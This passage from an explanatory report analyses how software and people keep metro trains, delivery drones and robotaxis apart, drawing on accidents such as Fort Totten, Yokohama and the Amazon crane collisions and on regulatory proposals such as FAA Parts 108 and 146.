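With moving-block control, each train measures its position, usually by counting wheel turns and correcting the result at beacons on the track, and reports it by radio. A computer on the ground sends the following train a limit just behind the rear of the train ahead, and moves the limit forward as that train advances. The following train's onboard computer continually checks whether the train can still stop before the limit, and applies the brakes just before it would be too late.

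The distance the following train needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} + m,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the time before the brakes take effect, $b$ is the braking rate and $m$ is a safety margin. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 2 seconds, a braking rate of 1 m/s² and a margin of 20 metres, this gives

$$d = 40 + 200 + 20 = 260 \text{ metres}.$$

At half the speed, the train needs only 90 metres, because the braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Trains can therefore queue closely when approaching a busy station. With 300-metre fixed blocks, the same train at 20 metres a second might need from 260 to 560 metres, depending on where the train ahead is in its block.

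The formula cautiously assumes that the train ahead could stop dead, but its assumption about the braking rate is risky. If wet or icy rails halve that rate, the train needs 460 metres instead of 260. In December 2023, a train on Beijing's Changping line slid on snowy rails and hit the train in front, and more than 500 people went to hospital. Engineers can assume a lower braking rate, but the line then carries fewer trains even on dry days. Washington has staff drive trains in bad weather, when workers are on the track, and when trains in both directions have to share one track, according to The GW Hatchet's *metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025).

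### When communication fails, and who restarts the trains

If train A is ahead of train B on a moving-block line and A's radio fails, the ground computer keeps B's limit behind A's last reported position. B is still safe unless A has rolled back more than the margin allows, because any forward movement by A only widens the gap. If B's radio fails instead, B receives no new limit. It may not pass the old one, and it brakes after a few seconds without a valid message even if it hasn't reached that limit. In both cases, a train needs new permission to go further.

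After a fault, stopping the trains is easier than restarting them, because staff must find out where the trains are and get them moving, often without the software's protection. In September 2011, equipment on Shanghai's line 10 lost power and staff began directing trains by telephone. A dispatcher let one train proceed without making sure the track ahead was clear, and the collision injured nearly 300 people. In Kuala Lumpur in May 2021, a driver was manually moving an empty train after a fault on a line that normally runs without drivers. The train went the wrong way and hit an automatic train full of passengers, injuring 213 people. Trains on that line spend very little time under manual control, so a serious accident during that time counts heavily against the manual procedure.

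Control-room staff do not normally separate trains. In Washington in 2009, they could change routes, hold a train at a station or slow it down to restore the timetable, but the NTSB found that they could not alter the limits set by the protection system. Their screens were also too imprecise to warn them of an imminent collision. Controllers decide what to do when the timetable breaks down, when someone collapses on a train, or when passengers have to leave through a tunnel that may contain a live rail.

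Remote staff may have to make these decisions without anyone at the scene. In October 2021, an earthquake derailed a driverless train in Tokyo. There was no attendant on board who could have checked the wheels, and about ten minutes later a dispatcher switched the power back on to move the train to a station. Damaged equipment under the floor then produced sparks and smoke.

Washington's safety regulator, the WMSC (2026), found that Metrorail has too few of these controllers. In December 2025 it accepted a plan to merge two of their jobs at one desk, so that one person sets routes and talks to train operators. This resembles the combined positions at Reagan National's tower, but software keeps the trains apart even when the rail controller is busy. The controller still has to keep trains away from track workers, so a mistake could be fatal.

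### The safety record

Metros define and count accidents differently, so accident rates for driverless and driven lines are hard to compare. Fatal collisions are easier to compare because they are hard to overlook. No collision between metro trains running without drivers appears to have killed a passenger. The worst accidents include the one in Kuala Lumpur and one in Osaka in 1993, when a driverless train ran past the last station and injured more than 200 people.

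If trains ran every five minutes in each direction, 18 hours a day, on the 1,000 kilometres of driverless metro open in 2018, they covered roughly 160 million kilometres a year. Ten years at that level without a fatal collision would, by the rule of three, put the upper bound on the fatal collision rate at about one per 530 million kilometres.

But a well-protected line with drivers can do just as well. London Underground trains have covered more than 2 billion kilometres since a crash at Moorgate station in 1975, and no passenger appears to have died in a train collision there since. That gives an upper bound of about one fatal collision per 700 million kilometres, though starting the count just after a disaster again makes the rate look lower. These figures are not enough to tell whether removing the driver makes fatal collisions rarer or more common. The record of a single line is even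 weaker evidence. KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* notes that Honolulu's driverless line has had no reported crashes or injuries, but it has been open for only three years.

Accidents on driven lines give a better idea of what software contributes. At Moorgate, the driver did not slow down for a dead end, and 43 people died. In Valencia in 2006, a driver took a curve at about twice the speed limit, and another 43 died. Equipment that enforced a speed limit could have prevented both crashes. The largest gain against this kind of accident therefore comes from automatic protection at grade 1, where a person still drives the train.

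### Doors, tracks and trains

Most deaths on a metro happen when people fall, jump or climb on to the track, rather than in collisions between trains. Many driverless lines have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped, and these prevent such deaths whether or not the train has a driver. Law and colleagues (2009) found that platform doors had reduced suicides on Hong Kong's railway by about 60%. Chung and colleagues (2016) estimated a reduction of 89% at stations in Seoul. Both cities installed the doors on lines with drivers, so driverless operation can't explain these reductions.

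Suppose, for illustration, that 40 people a year die on a city's tracks and that a train collision kills 20 people once every 40 years. Platform doors that prevent three-quarters of the track deaths would save 30 lives a year. Ending collisions altogether would save an average of one life every two years. If the city installed doors and driverless trains together, the doors would account for nearly all the lives saved.

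Nuremberg makes it possible to separate the two, because it has run driverless trains without platform doors since 2008. Sensors detect a person on the track and stop approaching trains. But in the braking example, a train at 20 metres a second needs 240 metres to stop even without a margin, so neither sensors nor a driver could save someone who falls just in front of it.

Platform doors also create a new place where people can get trapped. In January 2022, a passenger on Shanghai's driverless line 15 died after she was caught between the train and the doors. Staff trying to help her had reportedly switched the door out of the protection system, which let the train leave.

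Driverless lines also tend to be new, with modern trains, fewer junctions and better escape routes. Comparing a line built in 2015 with one built in 1915 therefore mixes the effects of these differences with the effect of automation. Converted lines allow a fairer comparison because the tunnels stay the same, but cities usually buy new trains and install platform doors during the conversion.

### Positive Train Control

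American main-line railways have adopted protection without automatic driving. In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its engineer was texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required Positive Train Control on busy passenger lines and on lines that carry certain dangerous chemicals. It set a deadline of 2015 and later extended it. The railways finished in December 2020, having equipped about 57,500 miles of route.

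The engineer drives as before. A computer on the locomotive stores a map of the track and its speed limits, finds its position, usually by satellite, and receives signals and other permissions by radio. It makes much the same braking calculation as a metro train, using the train's length and weight and the slope of the track. A heavy freight train may need more than a mile to stop. If the engineer is about to go too fast, pass a red signal, enter a work zone without permission or run through a wrongly set switch, the computer warns the engineer and then stops the train.

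This arrangement avoids some of the problems of supervising automation, because engineers keep driving and stay in practice. The software monitors them, which computers do well. Unlike TCAS, which gives an order that a person may ignore, the software applies the brakes itself. Engineers can come to rely on the warnings, but they still have to operate the train during normal running.

Positive Train Control can't prevent every collision. It does not detect a car on a level crossing, and it gives little protection when a train approaches another at low speed under rules that rely on the engineer's eyesight. It also took 12 years and cost the industry well over $10 billion, even though it left the existing signals, dispatchers and engineers in place. The federal requirement does not cover city metros such as Washington's.

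### Fort Totten: a train the software could not detect

Washington's metro trains had automatic protection and automatic driving on 22 June 2009, when a Red Line train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. The crash killed the operator of the moving train and others.

Five days earlier, technicians had replaced part of a track circuit there. They had to increase the transmitter's power before the circuit would show the empty block correctly. At the new setting, a fault in the electronics produced a stray signal, which leaked through the metal equipment rack to the receiver. The receiver registered it as the signal from the rails, so the block appeared empty even when a train was in it.

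Almost every train that crossed the block in those five days disappeared from the control system. Each also stopped receiving a speed limit, so its limit dropped to zero, but most were moving fast enough to roll into the next block, where the system detected them again. On the day of the collision, the operator of the leading train was driving manually, against the rules, and moving slowly because of a queue. His train entered the block at about 25 miles an hour and came to rest entirely inside it.

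The following train had stopped too. After 39 seconds, the control system calculated that the track ahead was clear and raised the train's speed limit from zero to 55 mph. The train accelerated automatically around a curve. The operator hit the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that by the time she could see the stationary train clearly, she could not have stopped in time.

The designers had made the circuit safe against a missing signal, but this fault produced a false one. The software also calculated each limit from the current state of the track and kept no record of where trains had just been. A train can't disappear between two blocks and reappear 700 feet further on, so a simple check for disappearing trains might have caught the fault on its first day.

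Other software detected that something was wrong and sent alarms to the control room, but faulty circuits across the network were producing about 8,000 alarms a week. The computer acknowledged and deleted alarms of this type after 60 seconds if nobody else did. Controllers had even less reason to act on them than the tower staff at Reagan National had to act on each conflict alert.

WMATA, which runs Metrorail, had also had a warning in 2005, when a similar fault nearly caused two collisions. Its engineers then wrote a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it, and the board included WMATA's failure to use the test in the probable cause. After the accident, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found the same type of stray signal in 82, though only eight of these signals were strong enough to need correction.

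### Yokohama: a train that went the wrong way

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train with 25 passengers was due to leave Shin-Sugita station, at the end of Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line. It set off backwards, reached 25 km/h in eight seconds and hit the buffer at the end of the track. Seventeen passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the accident to the cable that carried the outbound command to the motors. Vibration had rubbed the cable's insulation against a steel edge, and the cable failed on an outbound trip about an hour before the accident. The motor controller kept the last direction in memory, so the train continued outbound. It returned normally because a separate cable carried the inbound command.

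At Shin-Sugita, the ground system sent the train a command to go outbound again. The motors did not receive the new direction and used the one in memory, which was inbound, towards the buffer. The train still reported that it was set to outbound, because it took that information from a different cable. Nothing on board checked whether the train was moving the right way.

A moving-block system never treats the lack of a signal as permission, but here the motor controller received no signal and continued as before. The board thought this memory function probably came from ordinary trains. It is less dangerous there, because the driver at the front would probably notice the train moving backwards and brake. The designers had removed the driver without listing all the faults that a driver would have caught.

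The operator changed the software so that the motors run only when exactly one of the two direction cables is live, and the train brakes if it moves while neither is live. The operator also made the train report its direction from the cables that the motors use. Trains ran with drivers until the end of August, when automatic service resumed. These fixes were fairly simple, and engineers could have made them before the accident if they had asked what would happen when each cable broke. The board recommended that kind of systematic analysis for all new driverless trains in Japan.

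### Paris: converting a line while it runs

Paris opened line 14 as a driverless line in 1998 and later converted line 1, which dates from 1900 and carried about 700,000 passengers a day. RATP, the city's transport operator, kept line 1 running for almost the whole project. Workers fitted platform doors mostly at night, and trains with drivers began using them. The first driverless trains entered service in November 2011 and shared the track with driven ones until December 2012. Line 4 switched to driverless trains between September 2022 and the end of 2023.

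During the changeover, the same control system set the limits for trains with and without drivers, so a train could follow either kind in the same way. Sharing a line is much easier when one system separates everything on it. In the Maastricht controllers' simulation, by contrast, the software had no information about what the controllers planned to do with their flights. RATP could also add driverless trains a few at a time and run the service with drivers if the driverless trains caused trouble.

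The operator moved drivers to other lines or trained them for supervisory jobs, which helped it avoid a long dispute. On line 4, the shortest interval between trains fell from 105 seconds to 85, still far longer than the braking calculation requires. At full speed, a 120-metre train and the 260-metre gap behind it would pass a given point in 19 seconds. Station stops account for most of the difference, so faster boarding can add as much capacity as better software.

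### Washington: back to drivers, and back again

After the Fort Totten collision, WMATA kept all its trains under manual control for 15 years, apart from a partial return to automatic driving on the Red Line in the mid-2010s. The decision was understandable but did not by itself address the cause. Manual trains got their speed limits from the same track circuits, and the NTSB found that the faulty circuit failed to detect trains in both modes. An operator driving by hand might have been more alert, but would still have had a false speed limit of 55 mph and a curve ahead. Repairing and monitoring the circuits therefore mattered more than switching to manual driving.

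WMATA resumed automatic driving on the Red Line on 15 December 2024. Its *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives the number of station overruns, in which a train stops past the end of the platform.

| Period | Automatic, Red Line | Manual, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 24 |
| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 17 |

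Automatic trains made 674,249 stops in this time and overran about one in 3,200, a success rate of 99.97%. WMATA estimates that the whole system makes 1.15 million stops a month, which would mean manual trains overran about once in 40,000 stops. In the last three weeks, automatic trains still overran about four times as often per stop as manual trains.

WMATA traced a cluster of overruns at Judiciary Square to newer cars that falsely detected a marker on the track. WTOP News' *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025) reports that some operators also caused overruns by pressing a button that cancels the next stop. Neither problem affected the software that keeps trains apart. WMATA pointed out that other American metros don't treat overruns as safety events. Some also run trains shorter than their platforms, so an overrun matters less there.

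The regulator disagreed and in April refused to allow automatic driving on other lines. According to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*, about 38% of 217 overruns were by three or more cars. A train that goes that far past its stop could hit a worker or equipment on the track, and passengers might not be able to get out onto the platform in an emergency. These are real hazards, but they are much less likely than a collision to kill many people.

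The WMSC relented after software changes and checks on operators. WMATA extended automatic driving to the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May 2025, and Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reported 25 overruns there in ten days, ten fewer than the Red Line had at the same stage. The remaining lines followed on 15 June, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025). The WMSC then reported another increase in overruns and was still monitoring the problem in 2026.

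WMATA's main safety argument is that automatic trains don't pass red signals. In the first 16 weeks, no trains passed red signals on the Red Line in automatic mode, while three did on lines with manual driving. But manual trains made about five times as many stops. Even if automatic trains passed red signals just as often per stop, there was a 57% chance that none would have done so in that period. The totals since then cover all modes, and they don't show whether automatic operation reduces overruns. WMSC's *W 0430 Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) gives 14 red signal overruns for 2024 and 11 for 2025, and WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection 3* (2026) lists six in just over three months of 2026. At the 2025 rate, the chance of six or more in that time would be about 8%.

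The gains in service are clearer. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reports that end-to-end Red Line trips became eight minutes shorter, partly because WMATA also restored speeds of up to 75 miles an hour. Faster trains need more distance to brake, so the higher speeds depend on the protection system working properly.

In April 2026, WMATA's board approved a $913 million plan to prepare the Red Line for full automation, possibly by 2032, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. Streetsblog USA's *The Simple Design Change That Could Open the Doors to Automated Rail* (2026) describes platform doors 5 feet 7 inches high at all 27 stations and a radio-based control system that would let trains run closer together. The doors would help protect passengers even if trains kept their operators.

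The operators' union calls full automation premature and wants WMATA to deal with about $15 billion of repairs first (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board gives green light to plan to fully automate Red Line*). The union has an interest in keeping operators' jobs, but the 2009 collision supports its point about maintenance. The collision also supports replacing the old signalling, which is part of the automation plan.

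The day before the vote, a maintenance vehicle hit the back of a stationary Silver Line train and injured 11 people. Officials did not link the crash to Metro's automated systems, but work vehicles are a known gap in automatic protection. At Lathen in Germany in 2006, staff sent a driverless magnetic levitation train along a test track where a maintenance vehicle was still standing, and 23 people died. The automatic protection system did not cover the maintenance vehicle, so the control room staff had to make sure the track was clear.

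## Drone delivery: flight plans cleared by software

Software also keeps delivery drones apart, but they share the lowest few hundred feet of sky with helicopters, crop dusters and construction cranes. In the United States and Europe, much of the separation happens before take-off, when competing companies' computers compare flight plans without a controller. This method seems to suit the narrow problem of keeping drones apart. But comparing flight plans would not have prevented two Amazon drones from hitting the same crane in Arizona, nine minutes apart, on 1 October 2025.

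### Why there are no controllers

Software clears drone flight plans mainly because of the number of flights. The FAA forecast that the American commercial drone fleet would pass 1 million by the end of 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. If 1% of those drones were flying at once and a controller could handle 20 of them, the FAA, which is already short of controllers for airliners, would need 500 controllers on duty at any moment just for drones.

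Controllers' methods also work poorly for drones. A delivery may last only a few minutes, there is no pilot on board to answer the radio, and radar often can't detect small objects close to the ground. Crassidis points out in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule* that air traffic control provides no service in uncontrolled airspace, where many drones fly.

In the 2010s NASA began developing an alternative called UTM, for unmanned aircraft system traffic management. Operators exchange their plans digitally and settle overlaps themselves, under the aviation authority's rules. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*, a NASA study, describes the aim as managing this airspace without burdening controllers or their equipment.

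### Strategic coordination, step by step

The American and European systems both draw on F3548-21, a technical standard published by ASTM International. The standard's term for comparing flight plans before take-off is "strategic coordination".

An operator's software first turns the planned route into a chain of volumes, which are blocks of air with a start and an end time. Each must be large enough to allow for wind and navigation errors. The software then queries a shared discovery service. For each of the other flights, the service lists only roughly where and when it will take place, which company's computer holds the full plan, and a code for the plan's latest version.

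The software fetches those details directly from the other companies and looks for volumes that overlap in position, height and time. If it finds one, it can delay its own flight, change the height or choose another route. The two operators can sometimes agree to share the space instead, for instance if their drones can detect and avoid each other.

Finally, the software files its own entry, along with the version codes of the nearby plans it checked. The discovery service rejects the entry if a code is missing or out of date. Without this step, two companies could check the same empty airspace at the same moment and both conclude that it was free.

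Suppose drone A is flying east and drone B north, both at 20 metres a second and between 200 and 300 feet above the ground. Their routes cross 3,000 metres from A's base and 1,800 metres from B's. Each operator reserves a 600-metre stretch around the crossing for the 30 seconds its drone takes to fly through it, plus 15 seconds before and after.

| | Drone A | Drone B, first plan | Drone B, new plan |
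|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 14:00:00 | 14:01:00 | 14:02:05 |
| Reaches the crossing | 14:02:30 | 14:02:30 | 14:03:35 |
| Crossing reserved | 14:02:00 to 14:03:00 | 14:02:00 to 14:03:00 | 14:03:05 to 14:04:05 |

A's operator files first. B's software finds that the two reservations overlap and delays B's take-off by 65 seconds, which removes the overlap. Without the delay, the drones would have reached the crossing at the same second, but now they never come closer than about 900 metres.

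This is autonomous coordination, because no person approves the change. The change is easier to automate than an en route controller's decisions, since B is still on the ground. If the software can't find a safe plan or can't reach the discovery service, the drone doesn't take off.

The wide margins limit how many drones can use the same air. Each flight reserves the crossing for a minute, so at most 60 an hour can pass at that height. Shorter reservations would allow more flights, but drones would stray outside them more often. If flights have equal priority, the first to file normally keeps its plan. This favours a company that schedules pipeline inspections a day ahead over one that gets hot-food orders ten minutes before take-off.

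### What a cleared plan leaves out

The comparison works only if both operators file plans. If 80% of the drones in an area file plans, and the drones mix at random, then both drones have filed in only $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the pairs that might meet.

Drones also have to keep to their plans. Suppose a headwind slows drone A to 15 metres a second. It reaches the crossing at 14:03:20, when the airspace is reserved for B, and the closest distance between them falls from 900 metres to 180. NASA's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* therefore adds conformance monitoring, which checks each drone against its plan during the flight, and a service that alerts operators to conflicts. An alert helps only if the drones or their operators can still react. Acubed's *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation* reports that in simulations by Airbus, more participation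 improved safety even in dense traffic, as long as drones mostly kept to their plans. The researchers had not yet studied weather, which is a likely cause of deviations.

Approving a flight plan before take-off also leaves faults in the air uncovered. A drone with a failing motor may have to land at once, wherever it is, which makes its approved plan useless. It must be able to choose a landing place itself, and nearby operators need to learn quickly that it has left its route.

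Helicopters and small airplanes don't file plans with the discovery service. Drones mostly detect them with ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. According to GAO, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight by December 2025, and most relied on ADS-B In to avoid other aircraft. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, which ADS-B In can't. But people GAO interviewed said that cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and road traffic, and some ground radars have a short range.

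### The record around Dallas

Most of the American evidence comes from the Dallas-Fort Worth area. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver packages in the same airspace, using UTM to keep their drones apart (FAA, 2024). An FAA manager said the agency had never before recognised a third party to manage encounters between drones, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Makes Drone History in Dallas Area*. Axios' *Commercial drones clear major hurdle in Dallas* (2024) reports that the flights stay below 400 feet, away from most other aircraft.

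The FAA requires companies to show that their software works. According to its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, a company whose service detects overlapping flight plans must submit results from an approved set of automated tests.

The programme included 17 service providers and operators by January 2026, according to figures from the delivery company Flytrex published by DRONELIFE (2026). In June 2026 Flytrex and Wing said the system was handling thousands of "automatically deconflicted" flights a month without an airspace conflict, Unmanned Airspace reports. These are the companies' own figures, and "deconflicted" may include flights with no other flight planned nearby.

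If "thousands" means 3,000 flights a month, a year without a collision is 36,000 flights. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one collision per 12,000 flights, or about 83 per million. The true rate is probably far lower, but the record would also show no collisions if the software did very little. Two drones 2 metres across, crossing at right angles at 20 metres a second, touch only if they reach the crossing within about 0.14 seconds of each other. If each arrives at a random moment in the same hour, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 13,000, even at exactly the same height.

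Better evidence would include how many plans the software had to change, how close those drones would otherwise have come, and how often drones left their reserved volumes. The FAA and NASA are collecting operational data in North Texas. In its proposed rule, the FAA concluded from the programme that the industry can govern itself effectively in many aspects of running UTM. That conclusion addresses whether competitors can cooperate, which was a real doubt at the start, but it gives little indication of how often drones will collide when there are many more of them.

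### U-space in Europe

The European Union's equivalent is U-space, and its main regulation, 2021/664, has applied since January 2023. Each member state decides where to set up U-space airspace after assessing the risks. A certified service provider must authorise every flight in that airspace, using software to check that the flight plan doesn't overlap with others. Providers must also identify drones in flight, warn operators of restricted areas and tell them about nearby traffic. Member states decide whether to require conformance monitoring.

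Europe's rules deal more directly with crewed aircraft. In U-space airspace without air traffic control, pilots of crewed aircraft have to make their positions electronically visible to the service providers. In controlled airspace, controllers can close part of the U-space to drones while an airplane or helicopter passes through. This lets controllers separate crewed aircraft from a whole area instead of from individual drones.

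By early 2025, two years after the U-space regulation took effect, member states had set up very few U-space areas, and most experience came from demonstrations. A demonstration can show that the companies' systems exchange plans correctly. But because the organisers choose the flights and the faults, demonstrations give little idea of how often plans would overlap or drones would stray in daily commercial traffic.

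### The crane in Arizona

Amazon flies its MK30 delivery drones from a site in Tolleson, near Phoenix. On the morning of the collisions, a ground crew scanned the surroundings from a rooftop at about 6:58 and saw no obstacles, according to the NTSB's factual report, reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The crane had arrived at a building site at 5:30, but workers didn't raise it until between 7:30 and 8:00. Crews scanned twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday.

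The first drone took off at about 9:47 and hit the crane just under two minutes later, 1.25 miles from its base. The drone's planned height was about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones struck it between 150 and 165 feet up. The first drone's last recorded position, about 150 feet short of the crane, was still at about 200 feet. The two accounts don't quite match, but in both the route had no useful margin over the crane.

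The operator had stopped work and was examining the damage when another drone hit the crane, at about 9:58 according to NTSB Reports (2025). Nobody was hurt, but the first drone's battery caught fire on the ground.

The NTSB's factual report, which does not give a probable cause, shows that Amazon's check could miss a crane for hours. If crews scan every five hours and a crane can go up at any time, a new crane goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut that to 30 minutes, which is still long enough for many deliveries. Amazon added visual inspections for cranes, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025), and resumed flights two days after the collisions.

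Strategic coordination played no role, because the crane had no flight plan. The two drones' plans probably didn't conflict, since the drones reached the same point nine minutes apart. An onboard sensor that reliably detected the crane would have helped, as would an up-to-date map of obstacles.

The second collision is harder to excuse. If that drone took as long to reach the crane as the first one did, it left at about 9:56, seven minutes after the first had stopped flying. Software that closed the area whenever a drone was lost could have kept the second on the ground. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, said the repeat collision pointed to "a systemic problem". That description fits, because drones that share a map and a set of procedures will repeat the same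 mistake until someone corrects it.

A software change can have the same effect. In December 2024, Amazon was testing an update at a range in Oregon when two MK30s crashed after wrong altitude readings. Press reports attributed the crashes to rain on the sensors, but according to FLYING, the NTSB found in its final report that no rain fell in the area that day.

### Parts 108 and 146

American operators still need a waiver or exemption from the FAA to fly drones beyond their sight. In August 2025 the agency proposed to replace this case-by-case system with two sets of rules. Part 108 would cover the operators and their drones, which could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. Part 146 would cover "automated data service providers", the companies that compare flight plans and supply other traffic data.

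Under Part 108, operators would get a permit for simpler flights or a certificate for riskier and larger operations, as Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains. Under Part 146, the FAA would certify data providers, and an operator could be its own provider. Lint, who works for SkyGrid, a company that provides such services, argues that without Part 146 operators would have to build their own services or fly without certified data. SkyGrid would benefit from that rule, but he is right that the two parts depend on each other, because a drone can't avoid another company's planned flight without trustworthy data about it.

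The final rule is not yet out. On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent it to the White House office that reviews regulations, and its contents were not then public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may still differ from the proposal.

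### One person, many drones

DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) describes two jobs in the proposal, which does not mention pilots for these flights. An operations supervisor has final authority over the safety of all the company's drones. A flight coordinator watches individual flights and can oversee several at once if the manufacturer's instructions allow it. If the manufacturer showed that a drone needed no flight coordinator, nobody would have to watch it.

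Neither job would require an FAA licence. A flight coordinator would need five hours' experience with the type of drone in the past 12 months, and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 a week. The FAA would limit the controls to simple commands, such as a new height, speed or heading, and would not allow a joystick.

Industry groups objected to the ban on manual control, according to DLA Piper (2025). Someone inspecting a bridge may well want to steer by hand. The ban makes more sense for deliveries, because a person monitoring 20 drones on a map would find it hard to take manual control of one. If the video arrives half a second late, a drone flying at 20 metres a second is already 10 metres further on than the video shows.

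One flight coordinator can easily supervise 20 drones for most of the day, but not when they all need help at once. If each drone needs three minutes of help once in every ten hours of flying, a coordinator with all 20 in the air gets two problems an hour and spends six minutes on them. But if a thunderstorm or a loss of satellite navigation affects every drone at once, the coordinator has an hour's work, and the batteries may not last that long. The drones therefore have to return to base or land safely by themselves, and the coordinator can only deal with exceptions.

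Air traffic controllers are also concerned about communication. Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM* raises the questions of whether flight coordinators and data providers will have the training and equipment to communicate with controllers, and whether this will add to controllers' work. A system meant to spare controllers work could instead create more if every stray drone led to a phone call.

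### Who answers for a bad plan

The FAA calls its approach corporate responsibility. The company that operates the drone, rather than an individual pilot, must meet the requirements for safe flight and make sure its staff are qualified. If the company's software cleared a plan that led to a collision, the FAA would look first to the company.

Suppose, though, that the operator described its flight correctly and bought the comparison from an outside provider, whose software missed an overlap. The operator would still be responsible for the flight, and the provider could lose its certificate. Courts would have to decide who pays for the damage, and might divide the cost between the operator, the provider and the drone's manufacturer. They would need records of which version of each plan every company had at the time. The version codes in the discovery service should make that easier to establish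 than what a busy controller saw or heard.

European operators likewise remain responsible for those of their flights that a U-space provider has authorised. The provider must have arrangements to cover its own liabilities.

### Who gives way to whom

Drones currently have to give way to all other aircraft. Under the FAA's proposal, a drone would normally have right of way over a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists the exceptions: the airspace around busier airports, aircraft taking off or landing at any airport or heliport, and the most densely populated areas. More than half of the approximately 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed this change.

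The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots, said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". These pilots fly at the same heights as drones, mostly outside the areas where the FAA requires aircraft to broadcast their position. The exceptions protect aircraft that don't broadcast best over cities and near large airports, and least over the farmland where crop dusters work.

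Their strongest argument is that a pilot can't give way to something they can't detect. The FAA generally doesn't let drones broadcast with ADS-B Out, because so many signals could overload the frequencies. Drones do send identification signals, but crewed aircraft have no standard equipment to receive them, so the pilot would have to see the drone. At 140 miles an hour, a pilot who spots one hovering 1,000 feet ahead has less than five seconds to avoid it, and eyesight has the same weaknesses here as it did over the Potomac.

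The FAA wants to make crewed aircraft easier to detect. It plans to set requirements for a cheap, portable device that would let pilots keep their right of way, even in gliders with no electrical system. Drone companies told GAO that ADS-B In can detect a broadcasting aircraft miles away, and one warned that extra sensors would make drones heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. Many commenters to the FAA also supported wider use of broadcasting. But some pilots don't want authorities to track them, and others think drone companies should pay for the safety of their own flights.

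The portable devices also need more work. In tests in 2024, signal strength depended on where in the cockpit the device was, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. A pilot could switch one on and wrongly believe that drones could detect the aircraft. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments for two weeks and asked, among other things, whether the devices should warn pilots when they aren't working.

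Some aircraft will not always broadcast, whatever the devices cost, because police and military crews may have permission to switch off their broadcasts during sensitive missions. The FAA told GAO that a similar rule, which an advisory committee recommended in 2022, did not account for such aircraft. A drone that relies only on ADS-B In would not detect a police helicopter with its broadcast off, and outside the excepted areas the proposal would make the helicopter's pilot responsible for giving way.

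## Robotaxis: automated driving with remote human help

Cars don't compare their plans before setting off, as delivery drones do. No controller decides which of two drivers approaching a junction should go first. The drivers follow common rules and signals and judge what the other will do. A traffic light gives each stream of traffic its turn, but it runs through its cycle whether or not drivers obey it. Roads also have no separation minimum like aviation's, and two cars on an ordinary street may pass a metre or two apart at a combined speed of 60 miles an hour.

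A robotaxi joins this traffic as one more driver. Its software detects other road users, predicts their movements and keeps updating its path. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service, and its staff in remote offices help when the software's confidence is low. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. But the remote help broke down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. In 2023, a car from a rival company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over for safety.

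### Advice from a remote office

If a badly parked van blocks a robotaxi's lane, the software can request remote assistance, which Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, described in a letter to Senator Ed Markey. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path around the van. The software checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can reject or delay it, for instance if a cyclist is about to enter the path. The agent moves on to the next request, perhaps from a car in another city.

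The car's software controls steering and braking throughout a request for remote help, and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. Agents don't watch particular cars or look for trouble. A more senior team deals with collisions, the police and towing.

This is the reverse of the FAA's SMART tool, because at Waymo a person recommends and the software decides.

Unlike a remote helper, a safety driver sits in the car, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. This arrangement is human-on-the-loop, and it brings back the problem of staying alert. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

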